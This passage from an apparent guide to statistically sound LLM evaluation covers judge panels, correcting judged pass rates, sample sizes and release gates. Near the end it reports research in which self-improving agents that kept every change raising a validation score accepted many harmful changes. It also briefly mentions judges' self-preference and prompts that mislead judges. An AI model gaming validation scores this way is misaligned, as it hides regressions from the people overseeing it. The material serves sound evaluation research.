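On the first set, nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy. The nine actual judges gave the same verdict on 319 questions, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. Some of the verdicts counted as errors may be reasonable readings, since Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed.

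A panel still has some value, because a team may not know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the first set, and the panel beat that average by 4.5 points. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

In RUVERBENCH, the errors of three leading judges overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on coding records, but overlap this low can still make a panel less useful than the number of judges suggests. Suppose two judges each get 10% of criteria wrong, and both are wrong on a fifth of the criteria that at least one gets wrong. They are then both wrong on 3.3% of all criteria, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is about 0.26, so three such judges are worth about two independent votes.

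Repeated votes from one judge help even less with errors of this kind. Peng and colleagues found that three to five votes gave most of the benefit, because repetition removes random variation but not mistakes the judge makes every time. Lukassen and colleagues found that the same prompts tended to mislead very different judges, and that some emotional rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict.

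For the shop, a second judge from another model family is worth using on the criteria that can block a release. The returns manager decides when the two disagree. The manager also needs to read a random sample of the replies that both judges passed, because mistakes the judges share don't show up as disagreements.

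## How many cases and human labels does a judged comparison need?

The team can use the returns manager's verdicts to find the judge's mistakes. With enough verdicts, it can also correct the judge's reported pass rates and work out how many cases a comparison needs.

### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

Two numbers describe a judge that passes or fails each reply. Sensitivity is the share of good replies that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad replies that it fails. If the true pass rate is θ, the judge will on average pass

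observed = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ),

which is the good replies it accepts plus the bad ones it lets through. Solving for θ gives

true pass rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

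Suppose the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and passes 83% of the baseline's replies and 79% of the candidate's. The corrected rates are 0.63/0.70 = 0.90 and 0.59/0.70 ≈ 0.84. The true drop is nearly 6 points, compared with 4 in the raw scores. A judge with the same error rates on both versions shrinks every difference between them, here to 70% of its real size.

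But the candidate's replies are shorter, and the judge may wrongly fail more of the good ones. If the judge's sensitivity on the candidate's replies is 0.85, the candidate's corrected rate is 0.59/0.65 ≈ 0.91 and the drop disappears. The manager therefore has to mark replies from both versions.

Most teams will do better to give each version its own correction from the start. They could share one correction if the judge's error rates seem to be the same for both versions, but checking this takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.90 and 0.85, the manager would have to mark about 680 good replies from each version.

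Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly a shared correction can fail. Two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered maths and biology questions from a benchmark with an answer key, so the true difference between them was known. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Maths | Biology |
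|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| One correction shared by both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| A separate correction for each model | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++ (explained below) | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. This happened because the judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when grading Gemma. Its Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge) was 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The separate corrections avoided the confident mistake, but their interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better. Even PPI++ got only the direction of the difference right.

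On maths, J was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, and the interval for the difference included zero, so a team could have concluded that it was safe to use one correction for both. Yet the shared correction still produced a clear lead for Qwen where there was practically none. Fiedler asks evaluators to report sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and to say where the human labels came from. When these look bad, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than picking the method that gives the best-looking answer.

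### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which *ARES* uses to correct its judges' averages, does not require estimates of the judge's error rates. It combines many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientific data such as predicted protein structures. Applied to a judge, the estimate is

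(judge's average on many replies) − (average of judge minus human on a labelled sample).

Suppose the judge passes 83% of 1,000 baseline replies. The manager then marks 200 more, chosen at random, and passes 180 of them, while the judge passes 166. The judge is 7 points too harsh on average, so the estimate is 83 + 7 = 90%. With n labelled replies and N judged ones, the 95% interval is

± 1.96 √[variance of (judge − human) / n + variance of judge / N].

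For this judge, the margin of error is ±5.1 points. The manager's 200 verdicts alone would give ±4.2 points, so adding the judge makes the estimate less precise. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by weighting the judge's scores according to how well they track people's. If the judge is useless, the weight falls to about zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

| Method, with 200 human labels and 1,000 other judged replies | 95% interval |
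|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| Correction for error rates | ±7.0 points |
| PPI | ±5.1 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.6 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI is always at least as precise as the error-rate correction in large samples, and that a well-tuned PPI++ is the best of the three. They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' replies. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using two judges and a tenth of the votes (40 to 50 per comparison) as human labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 76 to 96 with the error-rate correction. In three of the six cases, intervals from the raw judge scores never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits of the data.

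PPI needs the labelled replies to be a random sample of the replies the judge is scoring. Suppose the manager instead marks 100 good replies and 100 bad ones, to see both kinds of error. The judge passes 90 of the good replies and 20 of the bad, so it passes 55% of the set when only 50% is good. It looks 5 points too lenient, and PPI therefore lowers the judge's 83% pass rate on the new replies to 78%, when the true rate is 90%. The error-rate correction still gives 90%, which is the main reason Lee and colleagues prefer it. PPI++ is the better default for a team that can label a fresh random sample of each version's replies. A team that has only an old collection of hard cases needs the error-rate correction, and has to assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new replies.

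Many researchers show that the judge agrees well with people, then run an ordinary significance test on the judge's scores without any correction. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to show that this produces too many false findings. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk is highest when agreement is "almost perfect", probably because even a small bias can produce a significant result when the judge has little random error. In one demonstration, hypothetical researchers combine several judges, hold back a validation set and use two human raters, but still get a false result that looks highly significant.

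Arawjo's free software, evalstats, applies PPI corrections to nine common tests. It needs at least 15 human labels to produce a result, but this minimum is not a recommended sample size. Arawjo also advises against using bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the data, with fewer than 100 cases.

### How many labels can a judge save?

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. However many replies the judge marks, PPI++ multiplies the effective number of human labels by at most

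1 / (1 − ρ²).

For the shop's judge, ρ² is about 0.31, so the factor is 1.45 and 200 labels are worth at most 290. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses the same rule as a reduction in the number of labels needed of about ρ², here 31%. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2, so the shop's judge is borderline.

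*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased method can do better than this with pass-or-fail verdicts and randomly chosen labels. It also proves that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it marks, so such a judge can at best halve the number of human labels. The shop's figures show why. A model that is right 90% of the time gives 10 bad replies in every 100, while the judge makes 11 mistakes per 100, so the judge's mistakes outnumber the bad replies it is meant to find.

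Dorner and colleagues often measured smaller savings than the limit allows. On MMLU, the factor stayed below two unless a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it was below two for every model. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of verdicts raised the factor, but it remained below two for models close to the judge's level.

A high agreement rate does not guarantee that a team will need fewer human labels, since even a judge that passes every answer can achieve one. It also does not guarantee a correct ranking. If a team knows only that the judge agrees with people on 85% of each model's answers, it can be sure which model is better only when their true pass rates differ by more than 30 percentage points.

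The limit is higher when checking an answer is easier than writing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. This may apply to the shop's judge, which is given the policy page and a reference answer. However, as the assistant makes fewer mistakes, the judge must also make fewer to keep the same advantage.

The error-rate correction needs an even better judge before it saves any human labels. Lee and colleagues derive how accurate the judge must be for the correction to beat human labels alone, assuming unlimited judged replies. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad replies must be right about 85% of the time if half the replies are good, and about 93% of the time if nine in ten are. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close.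 GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval. PPI++ also helps less when people's preferences are hard to predict. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), it brought only a marginal gain because the judge's preferences correlated weakly with people's.

These savings are for measuring one version. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) works out what happens when a team wants the difference between two versions that attempted the same tasks. If a judge's scores are worth an extra share g of labels for one version, then for the difference they are worth

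g × (1 − r) / (1 − s),

where r is the correlation between the two versions' true results and s is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. Two versions of one model usually succeed and fail on the same questions. In the 1,000-question benchmark comparison above, r was about 0.75. If the judge's errors on the two replies are unrelated, the shop's 45% gain shrinks to about 11%. The judge helps more when it makes the same mistake on both replies, because those mistakes cancel, but a fine-tune that changes the style makes that less likely.

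### How many cases does the comparison need?

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test of a given size will usually find, where "usually" conventionally means 80% of the time. For two versions that answer the same questions, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) derives it from McNemar's test as

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(share of questions with different results / number of questions).

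With exact grading on 1,000 questions, if the two models' results differ on 7.5% of them, the minimum detectable loss is 2.4 points. Smaller losses can still produce significant results, but less often.

A judge's errors make small drops much harder to detect. If the shop's judge marks the same two versions and its errors on the two replies to each question are unrelated, its verdicts will differ on about 24% of the questions, mostly because of its mistakes, and the measured drop will be only 70% of the true one. Together these raise the minimum detectable effect from 2.4 to 6.2 points. Detecting a 2.4-point drop with this judge would take about 6,600 questions.

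At the same 7.5%, the manager can detect a 5-point drop 80% of the time by marking both versions' replies to about 240 questions. The judge alone would need nearly 1,600 questions, and the team still couldn't tell whether the drop came from the candidate or from a change in the judge's error rates. Combining the manager's marks with the judge's using PPI++ might reduce the 240 by a tenth to a fifth.

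Asking each question several times also helps when answers vary a lot between runs. Jarmak cites an example by Evan Miller in which this cut the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. Jarmak advises estimating the variation from a small pilot, adding a margin, and not paying for a test that can detect differences too small to affect the decision.

Even very large tests can fail to separate similar models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that four of the nine neighbouring pairs among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro were too close to separate reliably, even with the benchmark's 12,032 questions. Studies of judges can also be too small. In *JudgeSense* (2026), which measures how much judges' verdicts depend on the wording of their prompts, roughly half the measurements on three of the four tasks were too small to detect an effect of the size they reported.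 An earlier version, with three judges from one supplier, had found that prompt wording had no effect on judgements of factual accuracy, but the larger study of 24 judges did not support that conclusion.

Calculating the sample size before the comparison avoids most of this. Ansari and colleagues, who studied judges' preference for their own answers, calculated that they needed about 114 cases for a 90% chance of detecting a win rate of 65% instead of 50%, and they used 620.

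### The candidate that tied 61 to 61

In *The Resolution Blind Spot*, Zhang and Fan (2026) re-examined a project in which nobody did this calculation. Its developers fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to teach computer science in Chinese, working entirely on a laptop. Over several rounds, they generated training examples, fine-tuned the model, had an LLM judge compare versions, and wrote new examples to fix the weak spots.

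The audit covers ten versions. One is the original model. Seven form a chain that began with a single fine-tune, to which the developers added further rounds of training. For the last two, they started again from the original model with a larger set of added weights and averaged each training step over eight examples instead of one. Zhang and Fan gave all ten the same 1,359 multiple-choice questions from two public Chinese exam benchmarks, after checking that none closely resembled the training data. These are six of the results:

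| Version | Accuracy | Change from the original, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.86% | |
| First fine-tune | 68.65% | −2.21 |
| Trained further on weak topics only | 67.11% | −3.75 |
| Version in use | 67.92% | −2.94 |
| Fresh start | 69.98% | −0.88 |
| Fresh start with fact-checked examples | 70.79% | −0.07 |

The version in use got 135 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, and correctly answered 95 that the original had got wrong (p = 0.010). Its accuracy on computer networks questions fell from 76.6% to 66.1%. All six versions after the first fine-tune in the chain lost a significant amount of accuracy, but these results are not independent, because the versions share much of their training.

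The developers' own measures had given the opposite result. An overlap score, based on the characters an answer shared with a reference text, rose from 0.29 for the original model to 0.51 for the version in use. In the judge's comparisons, the version in use also beat the first fine-tune by 87 wins to 39. The version trained only on weak topics had the highest overlap score and the worst loss of knowledge. Zhang and Fan conclude that these measures rewarded a textbook style.

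The developers first tested the candidate fine-tuned afresh on fact-checked examples in a judged comparison with the version in use. The comparison covered 144 open-ended questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. Each model won 61 times, so the developers discarded the candidate and kept the version in use. They later ran the exam questions, on which the candidate was the best fine-tune. It beat the version in use on 124 questions and lost on 85, a gain of 2.87 points (p = 0.0084).

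The other 22 comparisons were ties or verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places. Dropping them leaves 122 useful cases out of 144. If a share η of the verdicts is indecisive in this way, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference is about

N = [1 / (1 − η)] × [(0.98 + 0.84 √(0.25 − Δ²)) / Δ]²,

where Δ is how far the better version's share of the decisive verdicts lies above one half. Zhang and Fan's exact calculations give these sizes:

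| True share of decisive wins | Every verdict decisive | 20% indecisive | 30% indecisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 90 | 113 | 129 |
| 60% | 199 | 249 | 285 |
| 55% | 786 | 983 | 1,123 |
| 53% | 2,189 | 2,737 | 3,128 |

With 144 questions, the test could reliably detect only a true split of about 63% to 37% or wider. Reliably detecting a 55% to 45% split would take about 980 questions, and the developers had only about a 16% chance of detecting it with 144. Their 61 to 61 result was consistent with a true share anywhere from 41% to 59%, so it was very weak evidence that the two versions were equally good.

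Order-dependent verdicts also became more common as the versions grew closer, rising from about 12% when one was clearly better to between 15% and 22% when they were nearly level. Position bias would produce this pattern, but seven comparisons are too few to establish it. Indecisive verdicts are the smaller part of the problem, since detecting a 5-point gap would take 786 questions even if every verdict were decisive.

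The formula is also optimistic in treating each decisive verdict as correct. If the judge picks the better answer 85% of the time, a true share of 55% shows up as 53.5%, and the number of questions needed rises from about 980 to 2,000.

An overall tie can also hide a gain on a few questions. In an earlier round, the developers wrote new training examples to improve the model's answers to 39 questions on which it had scored badly. The judge's verdicts were 69 to 71 on the full set of 176 questions, but 22 to 9 in favour of the new version on those 39. That gain is probably inflated, since the developers had picked the questions because the old answers were poor, and some of the new training examples closely resembled test questions, including three exact copies.

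The audit also compares two programs for searching the project's documents. On 934 realistic student questions, the larger program ranked the right passage first 88.8% of the time and the smaller one 87.9%. Zhang and Fan calculate that confirming this difference would take 21,853 questions. Their figure matches the formula for two separate sets of questions, but both programs were tested on the same set, and the paired formula gives about 13,500. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* notes that commonly used calculators are built for unpaired comparisons, so this mistake is easy to make.

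Zhang and Fan's claim that the discarded candidate was better on some measures and worse on none goes further than their evidence. The exam questions are good evidence that it knew more computer science, but a 61 to 61 tie in such a small test can't establish that its open-ended answers were as good. A much larger judged test might still have ended in a tie, because knowing more and explaining well are different skills. The audit also can't separate the effects of the fresh start, the larger set of added weights and the larger batches, because the developers changed all three at once.

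Zhang and Fan acknowledge that they studied one family of models, one subject and one judge. A judge with less position bias would leave fewer verdicts undecided but, according to the table, would reduce the required sample only modestly. The audit also doesn't show how often other teams discard a better model in this way. Its remedy is at least quick, since running more than 1,000 multiple-choice questions took about three minutes per version on the laptop.

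## How do teams combine the results into a release decision?

The developers who discarded their best candidate after a 61 to 61 tie based a release decision on one inconclusive test. The shop has code checks, a benchmark comparison, rubric scores and groundedness scores, which can conflict. It needs to decide in advance which results block a release, which ones a person must review, and what to do when a result is missing or unclear.

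### Cheapest checks first

Teams usually run the cheapest checks first, so that a candidate with an obvious fault fails before anyone spends hours reading its answers. For the shop, the order might be:

| Stage | What happens | What stops the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Code checks | A program checks length, format and the version of the cited policy page | A broken format or an outdated page |
| Benchmark comparison | Both versions answer the same general questions | A loss beyond the margin |
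| Rubric and groundedness | The judge marks both versions' replies | Missing facts or unsupported claims |
| Human review | The returns manager reads flagged replies and a random sample | A confirmed false promise |
| Limited rollout | 5% of customers get the candidate | More complaints than the baseline gets |
| Full release | Everyone gets the candidate, and the baseline stays ready | A rollback trigger |

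If the first three stages reject seven candidates out of ten, the manager reads replies from three versions instead of ten. The order of the checks should depend on how many candidates each one rejects as well as its price, so a check that costs twice as much as another but rejects four times as many candidates should go first.

*Alteron* has a quick setting that runs a few cases whenever a programmer proposes a change, and a full setting that runs the whole set before a release. Microsoft recommends unit tests for a product's ordinary code, such as the templates that assemble a prompt. For the later stages, it suggests running the two versions side by side in production and comparing them in an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random.

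A limited rollout can expose faults that nobody thought to test for. A fault that affects one reply in 200 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 600 replies. Somebody still has to notice it, so the shop should count complaints and read a sample of the replies. The shop should also check that the experiment is running correctly. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify does this, partly by comparing the actual split of users with the planned one. If the shop meant to send 5% of customers to the candidate but 7% were sent there, the assignment is faulty and the comparison is unreliable.

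A team can roll back to the baseline quickly only if it has kept the old weights, prompt and index settings together and has decided what triggers a rollback. Rolling back can't undo a promise in a reply that a customer has already received from the candidate, so the shop should test refund terms thoroughly before any customer sees the new version.

### Failures that block on their own

In an average, a gain in one area can offset a loss in another, as happened with the false promises in the rubric example. *RAGWarrant* (2026), a scheme for deciding whether to replace one retrieval set-up with another, therefore makes its hard gates "non-compensatory". A candidate that fails any of them fails overall, even if it is cheaper or faster.

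*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) similarly advises companies that depend on a supplier's hosted model to assess each category of risk separately instead of using one global score. Zhou offers six categories for regulated software: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after changes, and misuse. The shop might block a release over a false promise, a leaked address or help with a fraudulent claim, send a fall in coverage to the manager, and only record a change in tone.

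If a single failure blocks a release, one mistake by the judge can block a good model. A judge that wrongly fails 1% of good replies will raise at least one false alarm 63% of the time when a model answers all 100 critical cases correctly. A person should confirm a judge's finding before it blocks a release. A code check for a definite fact, such as an outdated page number, can block a release without confirmation.

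The gate also needs an outcome for unclear evidence, such as the 61 to 61 tie. *RAGWarrant* returns "inconclusive" when the sample is too small or the interval crosses the threshold. The baseline then stays in use, and the team may collect more data.

### A weighted score with a veto

*LLM Readiness Harness* combines up to six measures into one readiness score: task success, policy compliance, groundedness, retrieval hit rate, cost and response time. The weights depend on the team's priorities, so policy compliance counts for 25% of the score when the team puts risk first and 15% when it puts speed first. A separate rule rejects any version that fails on policy, regardless of its score.

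One planted fault shows why the separate policy rule is useful. The prompt that lowered compliance by 8 points on customer-support tickets also raised task success by 3 points and made replies faster. With the speed-first weights, the compliance and task success changes together would lower the readiness score by only about 0.007. The gate rejected the prompt because of the policy rule.

That rule may be too sensitive. The 2-point drop it rejected on IT tickets was roughly one ticket in a test of about 60. The paper does not report how often the gate rejects an unchanged system, so it is hard to tell whether its rejections reflect real regressions or chance variation.

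The harness handles missing results by leaving them out and rescaling the remaining weights:

score = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ, summed over the measures that are present.

Suppose a candidate scores 0.9 on everything except groundedness, where it scores 0.4. With the risk-first weights, groundedness counts for 20%, so the total is 0.80. If the groundedness check crashes, the total rises to 0.90. The harness lists missing measures beside the score, but a team that looks only at the score could release a version because a test failed to run.

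### Thirty-six promotions and two rollbacks

Maiorano, who wrote that harness, also tested a simpler gate on a marketing assistant still in development (*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, 2026). The gate has a target for each of five measures. A build that meets all five targets gets "promote", one that falls below 70% of any target gets "rollback", and anything in between gets "hold" and goes to the engineers.

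| Measure | Target | Rollback below |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 80% | 56% |
| Context kept in long conversations | 90% | 63% |
| Safety tests passed | 95% | 66.5% |
| Answers with evidence, where required | 80% | 56% |

The fifth target is that 95% of responses arrive within 15 seconds. As printed, the published pseudocode would roll back the fastest builds, so a team copying it would have to reverse the comparison for this measure.

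Over four weeks, 38 runs of the gate led to 36 promotions and two rollbacks. Both rollbacks came in the first two runs, when only 50% of the answers that needed evidence had any. Without the evidence measure, the gate would have promoted both builds, which is good reason to think the measure was worth having. The runs show little about how the gate handles moderate regressions, since none of them produced a hold.

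The fixed targets are also loose. The assistant normally completed 92% to 95% of its tasks before the study, so its completion rate could have fallen 12 points without missing the 80% target. Safety is scored as an average too, so a build would be rolled back only if it failed more than a third of the safety tests. Of the 36 promoted builds, 34 had failed at least one. Maiorano reports that no later run rolled back a promoted build, but the assistant did not yet have outside customers, who might have found other faults.

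In a check of 60 individual cases, an LLM judge rejected nine of the 40 responses that the gate had passed, for faults such as invented product features and answers that broke off. It accepted 13 of the 20 that the gate had failed, and most of those 13 were slow but otherwise fine. Agreement between judge and gate was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.13. Maiorano reasonably takes this as a sign that the two methods complement each other, which would mean that a gate needs both.

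*How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) uses the same three outcomes in three layers of tests. A rollback in any layer blocks the release, which goes ahead only if all three layers return "promote". So far only one layer acts automatically, while the other two produce reports for the people who decide. Starting with reports is sensible because a team can see how often a new test raises false alarms before letting it block releases.

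### AGO and missing evidence

Zeloni and colleagues describe AGO, a gate that an IT consulting firm uses to assess its clients' retrieval systems. AGO has four outcomes: promote, manual review, block and not evaluable. It has a fixed list of critical failures, including a missing source, a forbidden phrase and leaked personal data. Any of these blocks the release, even if someone has mistakenly marked that check as informational.

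Unlike the readiness score, AGO never counts missing evidence as a pass. If a judge returns a malformed score, the software marks that check as failed and sends the case to a person. Replacing the score with zero would make the error look like a real, very poor result, and forcing it into the normal range could turn the error into a clear pass. However, the published formula returns "not evaluable" only when a case has no results at all, so the safeguard depends on the software recording a crashed check as a failure instead of omitting it.

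AGO also requires teams to test the judge for each new client. Two people independently label at least 100 answers, with at least 30% in the smaller class, and the team compares the judge's scores with their labels. Thirty answers are enough for a rough check. At first, the judge's findings can only prompt a review. They can block a release once the judge's measured accuracy is high enough and the interval around it is narrow enough. The team must repeat the test when it changes the judge model.

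Zeloni and colleagues tried this on 1,200 examples from RAGBench. The cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, had an AUROC of only 0.603 for detecting unsupported answers, compared with 0.783 for GPT-4o. The problem wasn't visible in the cheap judge's output, because every reply was in the right format and had a plausible explanation. GPT-4o's own AUROC ranged from 0.62 on legal contracts to 0.88 on another dataset, so a judge with a good average may still do poorly for a particular client. Both models are old by now, but the reason for testing a judge on the client's own material still applies.

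### Does AGO's estimate of risk add anything?

AGO estimates the probability that a candidate is worse than the baseline by more than a chosen amount, normally 3 percentage points:

ρ = P(candidate's pass rate < baseline's pass rate − 0.03, given the results).

For each group of cases, AGO represents uncertainty about the true pass rate with a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution, where k is the number of passes in n cases. The distribution is wider when n is small. AGO then draws many pairs of pass rates from these distributions and calculates ρ, the fraction of pairs in which the candidate is more than 3 points behind. It blocks the candidate if ρ is at least 0.8, sends it for review if ρ is at least 0.5 but below 0.8, and otherwise promotes it.

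A threshold of 0.5 makes the promotion rule depend on almost nothing but the observed difference. Suppose the baseline passes 90% of its cases:

| Cases per version | ρ after a 2-point drop | ρ after a 4-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A 2-point drop always leads to promotion and a 4-point drop never does, regardless of how much evidence there is. This is because the distribution is nearly symmetrical around the observed drop, so ρ passes 0.5 when that drop passes 3 points. More evidence affects only the choice between review and block.

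The simulation by Zeloni and colleagues confirms this. They made candidates that were truly 5 points worse and tested each version on 20 to 200 cases. A naive gate, which promotes any candidate whose observed drop is at most 3 points, promoted 29% to 42% of them. AGO with its default threshold promoted 30% to 44%. AGO did slightly worse, probably because the starting assumption in its Beta distribution pulls every estimated pass rate towards 50%, which shrinks the gap between versions.

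A stricter setting, which sends candidates for review when ρ is at least 0.4, promoted 22% to 35%. That is better than the naive gate at every sample size, but it still lets through more than a fifth of the bad candidates. The last row of this table is an estimate for a much stricter threshold, using a normal approximation that comes within about three points of the published figures:

| Promotion rule, 200 cases per version | 5 points worse | Unchanged | 5 points better |
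|---|---|---|---|
| Observed drop of at most 3 points | 29% | 82% | 99.8% |
| ρ below 0.40 | 22% | 76% | 99.4% |
| ρ below 0.05 | about 1% | about 22% | about 83% |

Requiring ρ below 0.05 is close to the non-inferiority test described earlier. It stops nearly all the bad candidates but also most of the unchanged ones, because 200 cases are too few to show that a candidate is acceptable. AGO could pass some of these unchanged candidates if it compared the versions case by case, but it treats the two runs as independent. This can make blocks less likely, although Zeloni and colleagues call it cautious and say it makes reviews and blocks more likely. With the standard errors from the 1,000-question benchmark, a 4-point drop would give a ρ of about 0.87 in a paired comparison, which would block the candidate, but about 0.72 in an unpaired one, which would only lead to a review.

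These figures cover only the statistical part of AGO. Another rule requires a person to review the whole version if even one case fails a check that counts. In the smallest simulated test, an unchanged version would pass all 20 cases only about 5% of the time. If the firm applies both rules as written, AGO will rarely promote a version without human review, though reviewers may catch many of the regressions.

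### Twenty checks and one sound candidate

The more checks a gate has, the more likely it is to stop a good candidate by chance. If 20 independent checks each raise a false alarm 5% of the time, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Real checks overlap, so the true figure is usually lower, but a team that sees alarms at most releases will soon start ignoring them.

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of checks, here giving 0.05/20 = 0.0025. It also makes real losses harder to detect. Another option is to repeat each flagged check on fresh questions and act only if it fails again. The table assumes that each check has 1,000 questions and that 7.5% of the results change between versions:

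| Rule | At least one false alarm | Detects a true 2-point loss on one check |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05 | 64% | 75% |
| p below 0.0025 | 5% | 31% |
| p below 0.05 twice, on different questions | 5% | 56% |

Retesting is the better choice if the team has spare questions. A sound candidate would need about one extra set of questions per release. The team could also combine the 20 checks into one for each of Zhou's six categories. This would lower the false alarm rate to 26%, but a loss on one small topic could then go unnoticed in its category's score.

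Non-inferiority tests need a different correction. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that the team doesn't have to make each test stricter if a candidate must pass all of them. A candidate that is unacceptable in French has at most a 5% chance of passing the French test by luck, and requiring it to pass 19 other tests can't raise its chance of release.

Requiring a candidate to pass every test can also block a sound one. If a sound candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it will pass all 20 only about 1% of the time. Raising that to at least 80% requires a 99% chance on each test, which takes about two and a half times as many questions. This is a strong reason for a small team to use formal tests for a few important measures and the remaining measures to identify what needs a closer look.

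### Small losses that add up

After each release, the candidate becomes the new baseline, as it does in *Alteron*. Comparing each candidate with the previous release is the right way to find out what one update changed. But if the shop accepts a 2-point loss in French four times, its French score will fall by 8 points even though every release passed.

Researchers who study drug trials call this bio-creep. Each new drug can be almost as good as the last, while the fifth is much worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated bio-creep in diagnostic software. Each update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. With a margin of 5 points, each update looked acceptable compared with the previous version. But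 every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so eight would lower both by 5.

The proposed remedy is to compare a candidate with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest and stopping at the first failure. This prevented most of the decline, but it slowed progress when the simulated updates were large improvements. The final model was then about 4% behind the one approved under a looser policy.

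*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) compares rules that need only one reference score for each category of question. A candidate must raise the average score by a set margin, and no category may fall more than a tolerance η below its reference. Suppose η is 2 points and the shop's French score starts at 80 and later reaches 88. If the reference is the score of the version in use, French has no fixed floor, because the reference drops after each accepted loss. If the reference is the first version's score, the floor is 78, and if it is the best score so far, the floor is 86. Measurement error can lower these floors by up to twice the largest error in a score.

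In simulations where gains in one category often harmed another, checking only against the version in use let some category fall more than 20 points below its starting level in 20% to 58% of runs. With either fixed floor, this happened in under 1% of runs. Hamm and Zhang also had a small language model repeatedly rewrite a prompt for six kinds of maths problem. Under two rules based only on the average score, 13 of 30 runs adopted a prompt that had lost more than 20 points on one kind of problem. In one run, the average rose from 39% to 61% while geometry fell from 29% to 8%. Later rewrites repaired all 13 losses, so a test of the final prompts would have missed them.

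Here too, the floors reduced the average gain. The average rose by 44 points when the rule accepted any improvement, by 37 when the floors were based on the first version's scores, and by 34 when they were based on the best scores so far. Checking against the version in use also prevented large losses in this experiment, but each run accepted only about four changes, too few for small losses to add up. The shop releases a few versions a year, so it can easily keep the first version's score and the best score for each category and check new versions against both.

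Teams that update constantly also have to consider how many of their accepted changes are harmful. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) measured this in AI agents that revise their own prompts and tools. When the agents kept every change that raised a validation score, 45.59% of the accepted changes made them worse. A method called TRUST reduced this to 2.78% and had the largest final gain of the gates compared, 24.84 points.

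TRUST starts with an error budget and uses part of it for each decision. With a budget of 10% and ten planned updates, an equal split would give the first update a test threshold of 1%. If that update passes, the second gets 2%, because TRUST aims to limit the share of accepted updates that are harmful, and the same share allows more errors as more updates are accepted. In practice, a language model adjusts the split to give promising updates a larger part of the budget. TRUST tests only the overall score, so a team would still need separate minimum scores for French or store credit.

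### Keeping the tests useful

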